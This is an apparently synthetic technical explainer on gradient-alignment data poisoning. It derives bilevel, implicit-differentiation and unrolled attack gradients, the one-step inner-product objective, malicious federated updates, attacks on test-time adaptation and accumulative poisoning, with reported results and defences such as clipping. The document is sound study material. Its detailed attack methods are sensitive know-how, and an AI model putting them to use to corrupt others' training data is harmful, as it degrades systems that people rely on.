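# Gradient alignment in data poisoning: approximating a learner's next update to first order

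## Background: data poisoning as two nested optimization problems

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers can often reach the training data without much difficulty. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors as points of access. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes PDFRate, an online malware detector whose users can confirm or dispute its verdicts. A malicious user could gradually degrade the detector by giving it false feedback.

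The simplest data poisoning attack puts a wrong label on an ordinary example. In stronger attacks, the attacker works out how changes to the training data would change the trained model, then picks the changes that do the most damage. This takes a lot of compute because the calculation includes a whole training run. Gradient alignment is a shortcut in which the attacker considers only one small learning step and shapes the poisoned data so that this step goes in a harmful direction. Judging the shortcut requires understanding the full calculation.

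### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A linear regression may have a dozen parameters, while an image classifier may have millions. The loss $L(S;\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a set of examples $S$. It is low when the predictions match the labels. Training searches for parameters that give a low loss.

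The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Taken together they point in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L(S_t;\theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$, and β is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If a parameter has slope 3 and β is 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.3. Gradient descent repeats this step many times. Practical optimizers add refinements such as momentum (a running average of past gradients), but the basic form is enough for nearly everything that follows.

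### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

Attackers differ first in their goal. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call an attack indiscriminate if it aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, and targeted if it aims to make the model misclassify one particular test example. A backdoor attack falls between the two. It aims to make the model fail on any input with a chosen trigger pattern, so the attacker must also tamper with inputs after training.

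They also differ in their budget, meaning the share of the training data they may change and how far they may change it. Lu and colleagues mostly let the attacker add poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the training set. They consider this more realistic than editing the learner's existing examples, which would require breaking into the learner's database.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In the worst case, the attacker knows the data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model, compute the poison on that, and hope it transfers to the victim's model. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this on spam and malware data. Poison computed on one linear classifier hurt another linear classifier about as much, and hurt a small neural network less. Poison computed on the network hurt the linear classifiers much less.

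For gradient alignment, it matters a good deal whether training is offline or real-time. In offline training, the learner collects a fixed dataset and then works through it in random order, so the attacker has to plant all the poisoned data beforehand. In real-time training, the learner updates on each batch as it arrives, as a recommendation system does with user feedback. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker can then fit each poisoned batch to the model's current state. This assumes that the attacker can see that state, which is a strong assumption for a model on a company's own servers but a mild one in federated learning, where a server sends the current model to many devices and combines the updates they return.

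### The bilevel problem

Write $P(S_{\text{train}})$ for the training set after the attacker has tampered with it, and $S_{\text{val}}$ for a separate clean set, the validation set, which stands in for the inputs the model will meet later. The indiscriminate attack, in the form that Pang and colleagues use, is

$$\max_{P}\; L(S_{\text{val}};\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(P(S_{\text{train}});\theta)$$

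The learner picks the parameters θ* that minimize the loss on the poisoned data, and the attacker picks the poison so that those parameters do badly on clean data. This is a bilevel problem, an optimization problem with another one as its constraint. Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. In a targeted attack, the learner's problem stays the same, but the attacker instead solves $\min_P L(x_{\text{target}}, y_{\text{chosen}};\theta^*)$, which seeks a low loss on the attacker's chosen label for the chosen input.

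Having the attacker maximize the same training loss that the learner minimizes might avoid the nesting, but a high loss on poisoned examples does not imply a high loss on clean ones. Lu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on a three-layer network for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.04% without poison and 98.07% with it.

The attacker needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison. The poison doesn't appear in $L(S_{\text{val}};\theta)$ and affects it only through θ*, so the derivative is zero if the parameters are held fixed. The attacker could estimate the gradient by brute force, nudging one pixel at a time, retraining, and measuring the change in validation loss. But MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a single gradient for 60 poisoned images would take 47,040 training runs. Calculus provides two ways to avoid these repeated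 runs.

### Implicit differentiation

Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker changes the poison slightly and the learner retrains, the parameters shift to a new minimum, where the gradient is again zero. The zero gradient at both minima determines how far the parameters move.

Three objects enter the calculation. Let $x$ be the list of numbers the attacker controls, such as the pixel values of the poisoned images.

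- $g = \nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta^*)$ is the validation gradient.
- $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, a square table of curvatures with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves.
- $M$ is the mixed derivative of the training loss, a table of the rates at which each parameter's slope changes as the attacker changes each entry of $x$.

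A small change in $x$ disturbs the slopes by way of $M$, and the shift in the parameters has to cancel the disturbance by way of $H$. In symbols, $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + M^\top = 0$. Solving for the shift and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(S_{\text{val}};\theta^*) = -\,M\,H^{-1}\,g$$

In the smallest possible example, the model is a single number $\theta$, trained to lie close to $N$ data points under the loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i(\theta - x_i)^2$. The minimum is their average. The curvature $H$ is 1 and the mixed derivative for one poisoned point is $-1/N$, so the formula gives $g/N$. This is correct because moving one of $N$ points by some amount moves the average by $1/N$ of that amount. In a larger model, $H^{-1}$ matters more, because the parameters barely respond to the poison where the training loss is sharply curved and can move a long way where it is nearly flat.

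The earliest gradient-based attacks used this approach. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derives its gradient from the properties of the optimal solution of a support vector machine, a classifier with a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss.

The computational difficulty comes from the Hessian $H$. With $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and Muñoz-González and colleagues report that inverting it takes time on the order of $p^3$. For a model with a million parameters, small by current standards, storing the Hessian alone would take about four terabytes. However, the attacker needs only the vector $v = H^{-1}g$, and a well-known iterative method called conjugate gradient can find it by solving $Hv = g$ using only products of $H$ with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Even so, Liao, Dangel and Yu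 (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, identify these solves as the main bottleneck of the approach, because every update of the outer variable (here, the poison) needs a new one.

The derivation also assumes a minimum with an invertible Hessian, which deep networks do not have, and better linear algebra does not solve this problem. Suppose a model has two parameters and its prediction on the training data is $\theta_1+\theta_2$. The data determine only the sum, so the minima form a line, and the Hessian has no inverse because its four entries are equal. If the attacker raises the training label by 1, the sum will rise by 1, but the increase might go entirely to $\theta_1$ or be divided evenly between the two parameters. The effect of the attack is therefore undetermined if predictions on the validation inputs depend on $\theta_1$ alone.

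Large networks have many flat directions. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, note that a model with more parameters than data points typically has infinitely many solutions with equally low loss. Adding any movement along the flat directions to the derivative of θ* still satisfies the equation. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian (damping) makes it invertible, but this only selects one of many answers. The bilevel problem itself becomes ambiguous, since it no longer specifies which θ* the learner reaches. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, observe that most analyses still require the inner problem to be strongly convex, which guarantees a single minimum. Without strong convexity, small changes to the training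 problem can greatly change the computed gradient.

Practitioners also rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, so the derivation's starting assumption that all slopes are zero is only roughly true.

### Unrolling the training run

The second route makes no appeal to a minimum. It treats training as what it is on a computer, a long chain of update steps, and differentiates through the chain. Suppose the learner takes $T$ steps from a fixed starting point $\theta_0$. Each $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on the poison directly, through the gradient at that step, and indirectly, through $\theta_t$. Start at the end with $a_T = \nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)$ and work backwards:

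$$a_t = (I - \beta H_t)\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_x L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T) = -\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t\,a_{t+1}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_t$ and $M_t$ are the same matrices as before, evaluated at $\theta_t$. The vector $a_t$ measures how sensitive the final validation loss is to the parameters at step $t$, and the sum adds up the poison's influence at every step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a metagradient; much of the literature calls it a hypergradient.

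In the two-parameter example, the ambiguity disappears. The loss always has the same slope in both parameters, so gradient descent from a fixed start splits any increase evenly between them. But the answer is specific to one run, because a victim with a different starting point or batch order will follow a different path.

For a long enough run near a well-behaved minimum the two routes agree. There $H_t$ and $M_t$ hardly change from step to step, and unrolling the last $K$ steps gives

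$$-M\left[\beta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(I-\beta H)^k\right]g$$

When $H$ is invertible and β is small enough, the bracket approaches $H^{-1}$ as $K$ grows, an equivalence that Vicol and colleagues review. Unrolling for only a few steps therefore roughly approximates the inverse. With $K = 1$, the bracket is β times the identity and contains no curvature information. Gradient alignment is based on this one-step approximation.

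Unrolling takes time and memory proportional to the number of training steps, as *A Stochastic Approach to Bi-Level Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta Learning* (2024) explains. The time is tolerable because the backward pass takes a modest multiple of the training time. Memory is the main obstacle because the backward pass uses the parameters from every step. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a naive implementation, which also stores every intermediate quantity within each step, would need terabytes even for a toy MNIST model.

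One can try to recompute the old parameters instead of storing them. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, ran gradient descent with momentum backwards, recovering each earlier state from the later one. Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the idea to poisoning, but with plain gradient descent, and there is a catch. To undo a plain step exactly one needs the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are the very thing one is trying to recover. Their algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters, a good substitute only if the steps are small. (Engstrom and colleagues avoid the problem by saving some states and rerunning training between them.)

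The attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues worked well on small problems. With 1,000 training digits and less than 6% poison, it nearly doubled the error of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It did much worse when Lu and colleagues ran it on all of MNIST with 3% poison. The attack took 27 hours against logistic regression, 239 hours against a three-layer network and 2,153 hours, about three months, against a small convolutional network. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy only from 99.13% to 99.02%. Unrolling doesn't account for all of the running time, since the attack also builds its poisoned examples one after another.

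### Where exact differentiation is still practical

None of this is prohibitive for small models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) describes attacks on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. The training sets held between 253 and 9,868 examples, and the victims were linear regressions and neural networks with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. The attackers computed their gradients by unrolling 30 to 100 full-batch training steps, depending on the dataset. The paper presents this as truncated training, but the victim trained for exactly as many steps in each case, so the attackers differentiated through the entire run and obtained the exact gradient for it.

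The attackers' objective weighed the validation loss against a penalty for poisoned points that look suspicious. When the penalty had a large weight, three existing defences often left the model worse off than no defence. That result should be qualified because the attackers knew the training data and the model, and controlled up to 45% of the examples. The defences also discarded 40% of the data however much of it was poisoned, which inevitably removes many clean points when the poisoned share is low. A new defence, BayesClean, rejects points that fall too far from the predictions of a model that also estimates its uncertainty. It did better than most of the other defences once the poisoned share passed 20 or 30%.

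The computation fit on two graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory each. The network for the loan data has 3,121 parameters, so storing them at each of 90 training steps takes about one megabyte. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. Pang and colleagues trained one for 20,000 steps before their attack began, and storing its parameters at every step would take roughly 900 gigabytes.

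## One online update: how the attack becomes an inner product of gradients

Nobody has to store 20,000 sets of parameters to attack a model's next update. In real-time training, the model has already reached some parameters $\theta_T$ by the time the poisoned batch arrives, and the attacker can no longer change how it got there. The learner's side of the bilevel problem then shrinks from a training run to one subtraction. Pang and colleagues start from this case:

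$$\max_{P}\; L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_{T+1})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_{T+1}=\theta_T-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L(P(S_T);\theta_T)$$

Here $S_T$ is the batch scheduled for step $T$, and $P(S_T)$ is the same batch after the attacker has tampered with it. Everything so far is exact.

### Expanding the loss

Let $g_{\text{val}} = \nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)$ be the validation gradient and $g_{\text{poi}} = \nabla_\theta L(P(S_T);\theta_T)$ the poison gradient, both taken at the current parameters $\theta_T$. Substituting the update into the validation loss gives $L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T-\beta g_{\text{poi}})$.

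Over a short enough distance, any smooth loss looks like a flat slope. If the parameters move by a small vector $d$, the validation loss changes by about $g_{\text{val}}^\top d$, which multiplies each parameter's slope by its movement and adds up the results. The movement here is $-\beta g_{\text{poi}}$, so

$$L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_{T+1}) = L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)-\beta\,g_{\text{val}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}+O(\beta^2)$$

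The attacker can't affect the first term on the right, and β is a positive constant. Dropping both leaves

$$\min_{P}\; g_{\text{val}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}$$

Suppose a model has three parameters, with $g_{\text{val}}=(2,-1,0)$ and $g_{\text{poi}}=(-1,3,5)$. The inner product is $-2-3+0=-5$, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the validation loss should rise by about 0.05. The largest entry of the poison gradient adds nothing to this estimate because the validation loss has zero slope in that parameter.

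In ordinary training, the inner product is positive because a clean batch resembles the validation set. The two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so a step that lowers one loss tends to lower the other.

The simplified objective has several conveniences. The validation gradient stays the same while the attacker adjusts the poison, so one computation of it serves throughout. The learning rate has dropped out, so the attacker does not need to know it. Momentum makes no difference to the objective either, since the running average of past gradients only adds a fixed vector to the step. And because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, the inner product is an average too, and the attacker can work on each example separately. (This last convenience fails if the network contains layers that mix information across the batch, which will matter below.)

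To improve a poisoned image, the attacker needs to know how fast the inner product changes with each pixel. This requires differentiating a gradient, which automatic differentiation can do with a modest multiple of the usual computation. Using ten rounds of adjustment, Pang and colleagues poisoned a batch of 100 images in 2.33 seconds.

### What the expansion leaves out

The next term in the expansion is

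$$\tfrac12\,\beta^2\,g_{\text{poi}}^\top H_{\text{val}}\,g_{\text{poi}}$$

followed by terms in $\beta^3$ and higher powers. $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss, as opposed to the Hessian of the training loss that appears in implicit differentiation. The term measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the direction in which the poison pushes the model.

Halving the learning rate halves the first-order term and quarters the second-order term, so the approximation improves as steps get shorter. Doubling $g_{\text{poi}}$ doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order term, so the approximation gets worse as poison gradients get longer. This matters because minimizing the inner product favors long gradients. If the curvature is at most $\Lambda$ in every direction, the second-order term is at most $\tfrac12\Lambda\beta^2\|g_{\text{poi}}\|^2$.

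Where the validation loss curves upwards, as it does around a minimum, the missing term is positive and a poison does more damage than the attacker predicted. This error matters mainly when the attacker chooses between poisons, because the one with the best first-order score may not do the most damage. The risk of choosing wrongly is greatest for a model that already fits the validation data well, because $g_{\text{val}}$ is then close to zero and most of the possible damage comes from curvature.

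An example with two parameters shows the error. Let the validation loss be $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2)$, which curves ten times as sharply in $\theta_2$ as in $\theta_1$. The model is at $(1,\,0.05)$, near the minimum in $\theta_2$, so the validation gradient is $(1,\,0.5)$. The attacker can produce one of two poison gradients, $a=(-1,0)$ or $b=(0,-1)$.

The inner products are $-1$ and $-0.5$, so the predicted increases are β for $a$ and $0.5\beta$ for $b$. The true increases are easy to work out because the loss is quadratic:

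- Poison $a$ moves the model to $(1+\beta,\,0.05)$ and raises the loss by $\beta+\tfrac12\beta^2$.
- Poison $b$ moves it to $(1,\,0.05+\beta)$ and raises the loss by $0.5\beta+5\beta^2$.

| Learning rate β | Predicted, $a$ | Predicted, $b$ | True, $a$ | True, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01005 | 0.0055 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

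An attacker who relies on the inner product picks $a$ at every learning rate, which is the right choice until β reaches 1/9, where the true increases are equal. Beyond that point $b$ does more harm, and at β = 0.5 it does more than twice as much. The slope at the starting point does not reflect this, because the steep part of the wall is further along.

### How this relates to the exact methods

Implicit differentiation gives the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poison as $-M H^{-1} g_{\text{val}}$, where $M$ is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to the poison, $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the validation gradient. The corresponding gradient of the first-order objective is $-\beta M g_{\text{val}}$. At the same parameters, the only difference is that $\beta$ times the identity matrix replaces $H^{-1}$.

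In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) use the full formula against deep networks. They restart the inner training every few rounds so that the poison does not become specific to one minimum. If the identity replaces the inverse Hessian, the attacker doesn't need the Hessian to be invertible and has no linear system to solve.

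The identity weights all directions equally, whereas $H^{-1}$ accounts for the difference between flat and steep ones. Equal weighting is correct for a single update, because the learner just multiplies the gradient by β. It becomes an approximation when the attacker wants to influence the model at the end of training.

Unrolling one step comes closer still. Its formula is

$$-\beta\,M\,\nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_{T+1})$$

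which is the alignment formula with the validation gradient taken after the step instead of before it. To leading order, the later gradient equals $g_{\text{val}}-\beta H_{\text{val}}\,g_{\text{poi}}$. Putting this into the formula adds $\beta^2 M H_{\text{val}}\,g_{\text{poi}}$, which is exactly the derivative of the discarded second-order term.

In the valley example with β = 0.5 and poison $b$, the validation gradient is $(1,\,0.5)$ before the step and $(1,\,5.5)$ after it, so an attacker who unrolls the step finds the validation loss eleven times as steep in the second parameter. Unrolling requires a new validation gradient every time the poison changes. For one step that takes fairly little compute, and an attacker who knows the learning rate has little reason not to do it.

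### Direction, length and cosine similarity

The sign of the objective depends on the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues note that a targeted attack turns the bilevel problem into a minimization inside a minimization. Let $g_{\text{tgt}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the attacker's chosen label. One update lowers this loss by about $\beta\,g_{\text{tgt}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}$, so the attacker maximizes the inner product.

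To lower accuracy, the attacker therefore points the poison gradient opposite the validation gradient. In a targeted attack, the attacker points it in the same direction as the target gradient. If the poison gradient matched the target gradient exactly, the learner would take the same step as if the attacker had added the target image to the batch with the wrong label.

Many attacks optimize the cosine similarity instead of the inner product:

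$$\cos(g_{\text{val}},g_{\text{poi}})=\frac{g_{\text{val}}^\top g_{\text{poi}}}{\|g_{\text{val}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}$$

Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. The attacker can't change the validation gradient's length, so dividing by it doesn't affect the choice of poison, but the length of the poison gradient determines how far the model moves. In the valley example, the poison gradient $(-0.01,\,0)$ has the same cosine similarity as $a$ but does about a hundredth of the damage.

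Pang and colleagues showed how much the gradient's length can matter. In a simulation of federated learning, they multiplied the loss on a poisoned batch by various factors, which lengthens the gradient but leaves its direction, and therefore the cosine, unchanged. The model classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After one update, its accuracy was 83.32% with no scaling, 65.28% with a factor of 10, 41.12% with a factor of 20, and 10.18% with a factor of 50, which is no better than guessing.

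The learner can remove this advantage by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 10, accuracy after the update was about 72% for both larger factors. With a limit of 1, the attack had almost no effect, but Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows ordinary training.

Cosine similarity makes more sense against a learner that clips or rescales gradients, because the attacker then controls little besides their direction. It also keeps a few examples with very long gradients from dominating the objective. But the attacker can't predict the amount of damage from cosine similarity alone.

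### When participants send gradients

A malicious participant in federated learning can send any list of numbers $u$ as its update, without having to find images that produce a harmful gradient. The first-order objective is to minimize $g_{\text{val}}^\top u$. Without a limit on $u$, this has no solution, since doubling any harmful update doubles the predicted damage. Pang and colleagues therefore require $\|u\|\le\eta$.

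With the ordinary Euclidean length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g_{\text{val}}^\top u\;\ge\;-\|g_{\text{val}}\|\,\|u\|\;\ge\;-\eta\,\|g_{\text{val}}\|$$

and both sides are equal when $u$ has length η and points directly away from the validation gradient:

$$u^*=-\eta\,\frac{g_{\text{val}}}{\|g_{\text{val}}\|}$$

The predicted rise in the validation loss is $\beta\eta\|g_{\text{val}}\|$. The attacker achieves it by reversing the update that would have lowered this loss most. An attacker without validation data can approximate this by flipping the sign of the gradient on a clean batch, since that gradient and the validation gradient are roughly aligned in a partly trained model. Pang and colleagues use this approximation as a starting point.

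The best update depends on how the server measures an update's size. If the limit applies to each entry separately, every entry should be $\pm\eta$, with the opposite sign to the corresponding entry of $g_{\text{val}}$. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) solves a related problem with an ellipsoidal limit. For a limit of the form $u^\top Q u\le\eta^2$, its method gives an update in the direction $-Q^{-1}g_{\text{val}}$. If $Q$ were the Hessian of the training loss, this would be the vector from implicit differentiation with its sign reversed.

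These updates are optimal only for the linear objective. In the valley example with η = 1 and β = 0.5, the Euclidean solution is about $(-0.89,\,-0.45)$. Its predicted loss increase is 0.56 and its true increase is 0.91, but poison $b$, which has the same length, raises the loss by 1.5.

### How much damage one poisoned update does

An attacker who can only alter images has far less freedom, because the poison gradient has to come from images that still look normal. Pang and colleagues tested this on the ResNet-18 image classifier after 40 passes through the clean CIFAR-10 training data. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 100 images. The attacker could alter every image in the batch, but there was a limit on how much each pixel could change, with pixel values measured from 0 to 1.

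The test used two versions of the network. The standard version uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal features by their mean and variance across the batch. The other uses group normalization, which computes these statistics within each image.

| Batch used for the update | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 83.38% | 82.99% |
| Clean | 84.07% | 83.58% |
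| Poisoned, pixel limit 8/255 | 82.11% | 79.33% |
| Poisoned, pixel limit 16/255 | 80.85% | 78.46% |
| Poisoned, pixel limit 0.1 | 80.52% | 77.61% |

In the standard network, the poisoned update lowered accuracy by 1.27, 2.53 and 2.86 percentage points as the pixel limit grew. A clean batch would have raised accuracy by 0.69 points, so the attack's effect relative to a clean update was larger by that amount. The added damage shrank quickly as the limit grew. Raising the limit by about 60%, from 16/255 to 0.1, lowered accuracy by only another third of a point.

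A poisoned batch can harm a network with batch normalization by distorting the shared statistics, independently of the gradient. Group normalization has no shared statistics, so the loss of accuracy there must come from the change in the parameters. This loss was larger than with batch normalization at every pixel limit.

A drop of one to five points from a single batch is real but modest. Pang and colleagues attribute its size to the objective, which greedily damages the model at each step without changing $\theta_T$ beforehand. They then add a preparatory phase that makes the model more sensitive to the final batch. They did not compare the inner product with exact one-step unrolling, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from the missing curvature term. The scaling experiment suggests that the length of the gradient was a large part of the problem, since a single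 update could destroy the model when the update's size was unlimited.

### Models that adapt at test time

Some models keep learning after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to each batch of incoming inputs before classifying them, which helps if, for example, the new photographs are blurrier than those it trained on. The inputs have no labels, so the model minimizes a substitute loss. TENT, a widely used method, minimizes the entropy of the predictions, which makes the model more confident in them. Most methods take a single gradient step per batch, so the one-step objective seems well suited to attacking them.

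Attackers have mostly used an even simpler approximation. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, write the attack as a bilevel problem with a one-step inner update, then assume that the updated parameters equal the current ones. This is cruder than gradient alignment because it drops the inner product of gradients as well as the second-order term.

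The attack works even though it ignores the gradient step, because adaptive models usually recompute their batch-normalization statistics from the incoming batch. A malicious image shifts the mean and variance, which changes the predictions for other people's images in the same batch before any learning takes place. For networks without batch normalization, Wu and colleagues have to include the gradient step.

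Their attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see the other images in the batch. For each of the six adaptation methods tested, putting 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen image in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs. Wu and colleagues report that leaving the gradient step out of the attacker's calculation gave comparable or better results and avoided the heavy computation of the bilevel version.

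The neglected parameter update made the attack less successful when the attacker had few malicious images. On CIFAR-100-C, another dataset of corrupted images, an attack with 10 malicious images succeeded in 46.8% of trials if the model only recomputed its statistics, and in 26 to 32% if it also updated its parameters. With 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded almost every time in both cases.

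Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that such poison may exploit the statistics of one batch and leave the learned parameters largely unchanged. They put the poisoned images in their own batches, between other users' batches, and denied the attacker access to other users' images and to the current parameters. In this setting, an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 18.28% to 20.05%. The test changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the batch statistics.

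Su and colleagues raised the error to about 36% with their own attacks, which also don't differentiate through the update. They make images that the model misclassifies but whose internal features stay close to those of clean images, and rely on the adaptation to reinforce the mistakes. They use a surrogate in place of the model's current parameters and train it to match the model's outputs on the attacker's inputs.

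This allowed them to test how much the attacker's choice of parameters matters. One of their attacks steers each image towards a confident wrong answer. Averaged over three adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, it produced an error of 45.5% when computed on the true current parameters and nearly as much, 42.0%, on the surrogate, but only 27.7% on the original model from before any adaptation. However, another attack, which spreads the prediction across all the wrong classes, did better on CIFAR-100-C with the original model than with the current one when the features were unconstrained.

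In a federated system, the attacker also has to guess what the other participants will send. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the next shared model by adding the average of the others' recent updates and the attacker's own update to the current model. Half of the ten participants were malicious and poisoned half of the images in their batches. The accuracy of honest participants using TENT fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.13% to 55.15% on CIFAR-100-C. Attackers with full access to the model's parameters lowered these figures by only about another half point, so the estimate was good enough for this purpose.

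Nguyen and Nguyen compute their whole attack on the original model. They want the adapted model to give a chosen label to any image that carries a trigger pattern. The attacker's gradient reaches the malicious images only through the batch statistics, so these images have to share a batch with the triggered ones. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded for 79 to 96% of triggered images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. The success rate was only about 13% against CoTTA, which averages the model's weights over time, but a modified version raised it to about 41%.

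## Accumulative poisoning: preparing the model before the damaging update

One poisoned batch of normal-looking images did limited damage in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, partly because the attacker had to take the current parameters as given. But in real-time training those parameters come from earlier batches, and an attacker who can alter one batch may be able to alter its predecessors too. Accumulative poisoning, which Pang and colleagues introduced, uses the earlier batches to move the model to a place where one later batch does much more harm. They call the later batch the trigger batch. (In a backdoor attack, a trigger is a pattern in an input after training. Here it is training data, and the harm comes from learning on it.)

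Accuracy has to stay roughly level during the preparation, since an operator who sees it sliding can stop the training.

### The two parts of the objective

The one-step attack lowers the inner product of the validation gradient and the poison gradient. Both gradients depend on where the model is, so the inner product can be written as a function of the parameters:

$$\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(S_{\text{val}};\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(P(S_T);\theta)$$

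Let $\tilde\theta_T$ be the parameters that the model reaches after the preparation, and $\theta_T$ the parameters it would have reached on clean data. The accumulative attacker wants

$$\min\;\phi(\tilde\theta_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(S_{\text{val}};\tilde\theta_T)\le L(S_{\text{val}};\theta_T)+\gamma$$

where γ is the rise in validation loss that the attacker is prepared to risk.

The attacker can't set the parameters directly. At each earlier step $t$ the attacker can only supply a poisoned batch, whose gradient $g_{\text{acc}}$ the learner multiplies by β and subtracts. To first order, this changes the inner product to

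$$\phi(\theta_t-\beta g_{\text{acc}})\approx\phi(\theta_t)-\beta\,g_{\text{acc}}^\top\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta_t)$$

so the preparatory gradient should point along $\nabla_\theta\phi$. It should also point along $g_{\text{clean}}$, the gradient of the same batch before tampering, because ordinary learning is what keeps accuracy up. Pang and colleagues add the two directions together:

$$\max\;g_{\text{acc}}^\top\big[\,g_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta_t)\,\big]$$

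The constant λ sets the weight on preparation. This is gradient alignment again, with a new direction to align to.

That direction requires second derivatives. The inner product is already made of slopes, so its own slope depends on how those slopes change as the parameters move, which is curvature. By the product rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\phi = H_{\text{val}}\,g_{\text{tri}}+H_{\text{tri}}\,g_{\text{val}}$$

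where $g_{\text{tri}}$ is the gradient of the trigger batch and $H_{\text{val}}$ and $H_{\text{tri}}$ are the Hessians of the validation loss and the trigger batch's loss. The attacker needs only these two products, never the full Hessians, and automatic differentiation supplies them at a modest price. Pang and colleagues measured 2.47 seconds per batch, about 6% more than for the plain attack. If the attacker also keeps adjusting the trigger images during the preparation, the calculation involves third derivatives.

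The valley example shows how a model can become more fragile while its validation loss falls. The validation loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2)$ and the model is at $(1,\,0.05)$. Suppose that the trigger batch has gradient $(0,-1)$ wherever the model is, and that the clean gradient equals the validation gradient, $(1,\,0.5)$. Then the inner product $\phi$ is $-10\,\theta_2$, and its gradient is $(0,-10)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bracket in the objective is $(1,-0.5)$. A small descent step along it, with step size $\beta$, lowers the validation loss by about $0.75\beta$, so monitoring that loss would show progress, but the step also lowers $\phi$ by $5\beta$.

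Now suppose that a series of preparatory updates moves the model to about $(0.894,\,0.15)$, down the gentle slope and up the steep one. The validation loss is 0.5125, the same as at the start, so the loss alone doesn't reveal the move. At a learning rate of 0.1, the trigger batch would have raised the loss by 0.1 from the old position, but would raise it by 0.2 from the new one.

### Where the attacker approximates

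The attacker uses second derivatives to predict how the inner product will change as the model moves, but ignores curvature along the trigger step itself, so the inner product remains a first-order estimate of the trigger's damage. Each preparatory step adds another first-order estimate.

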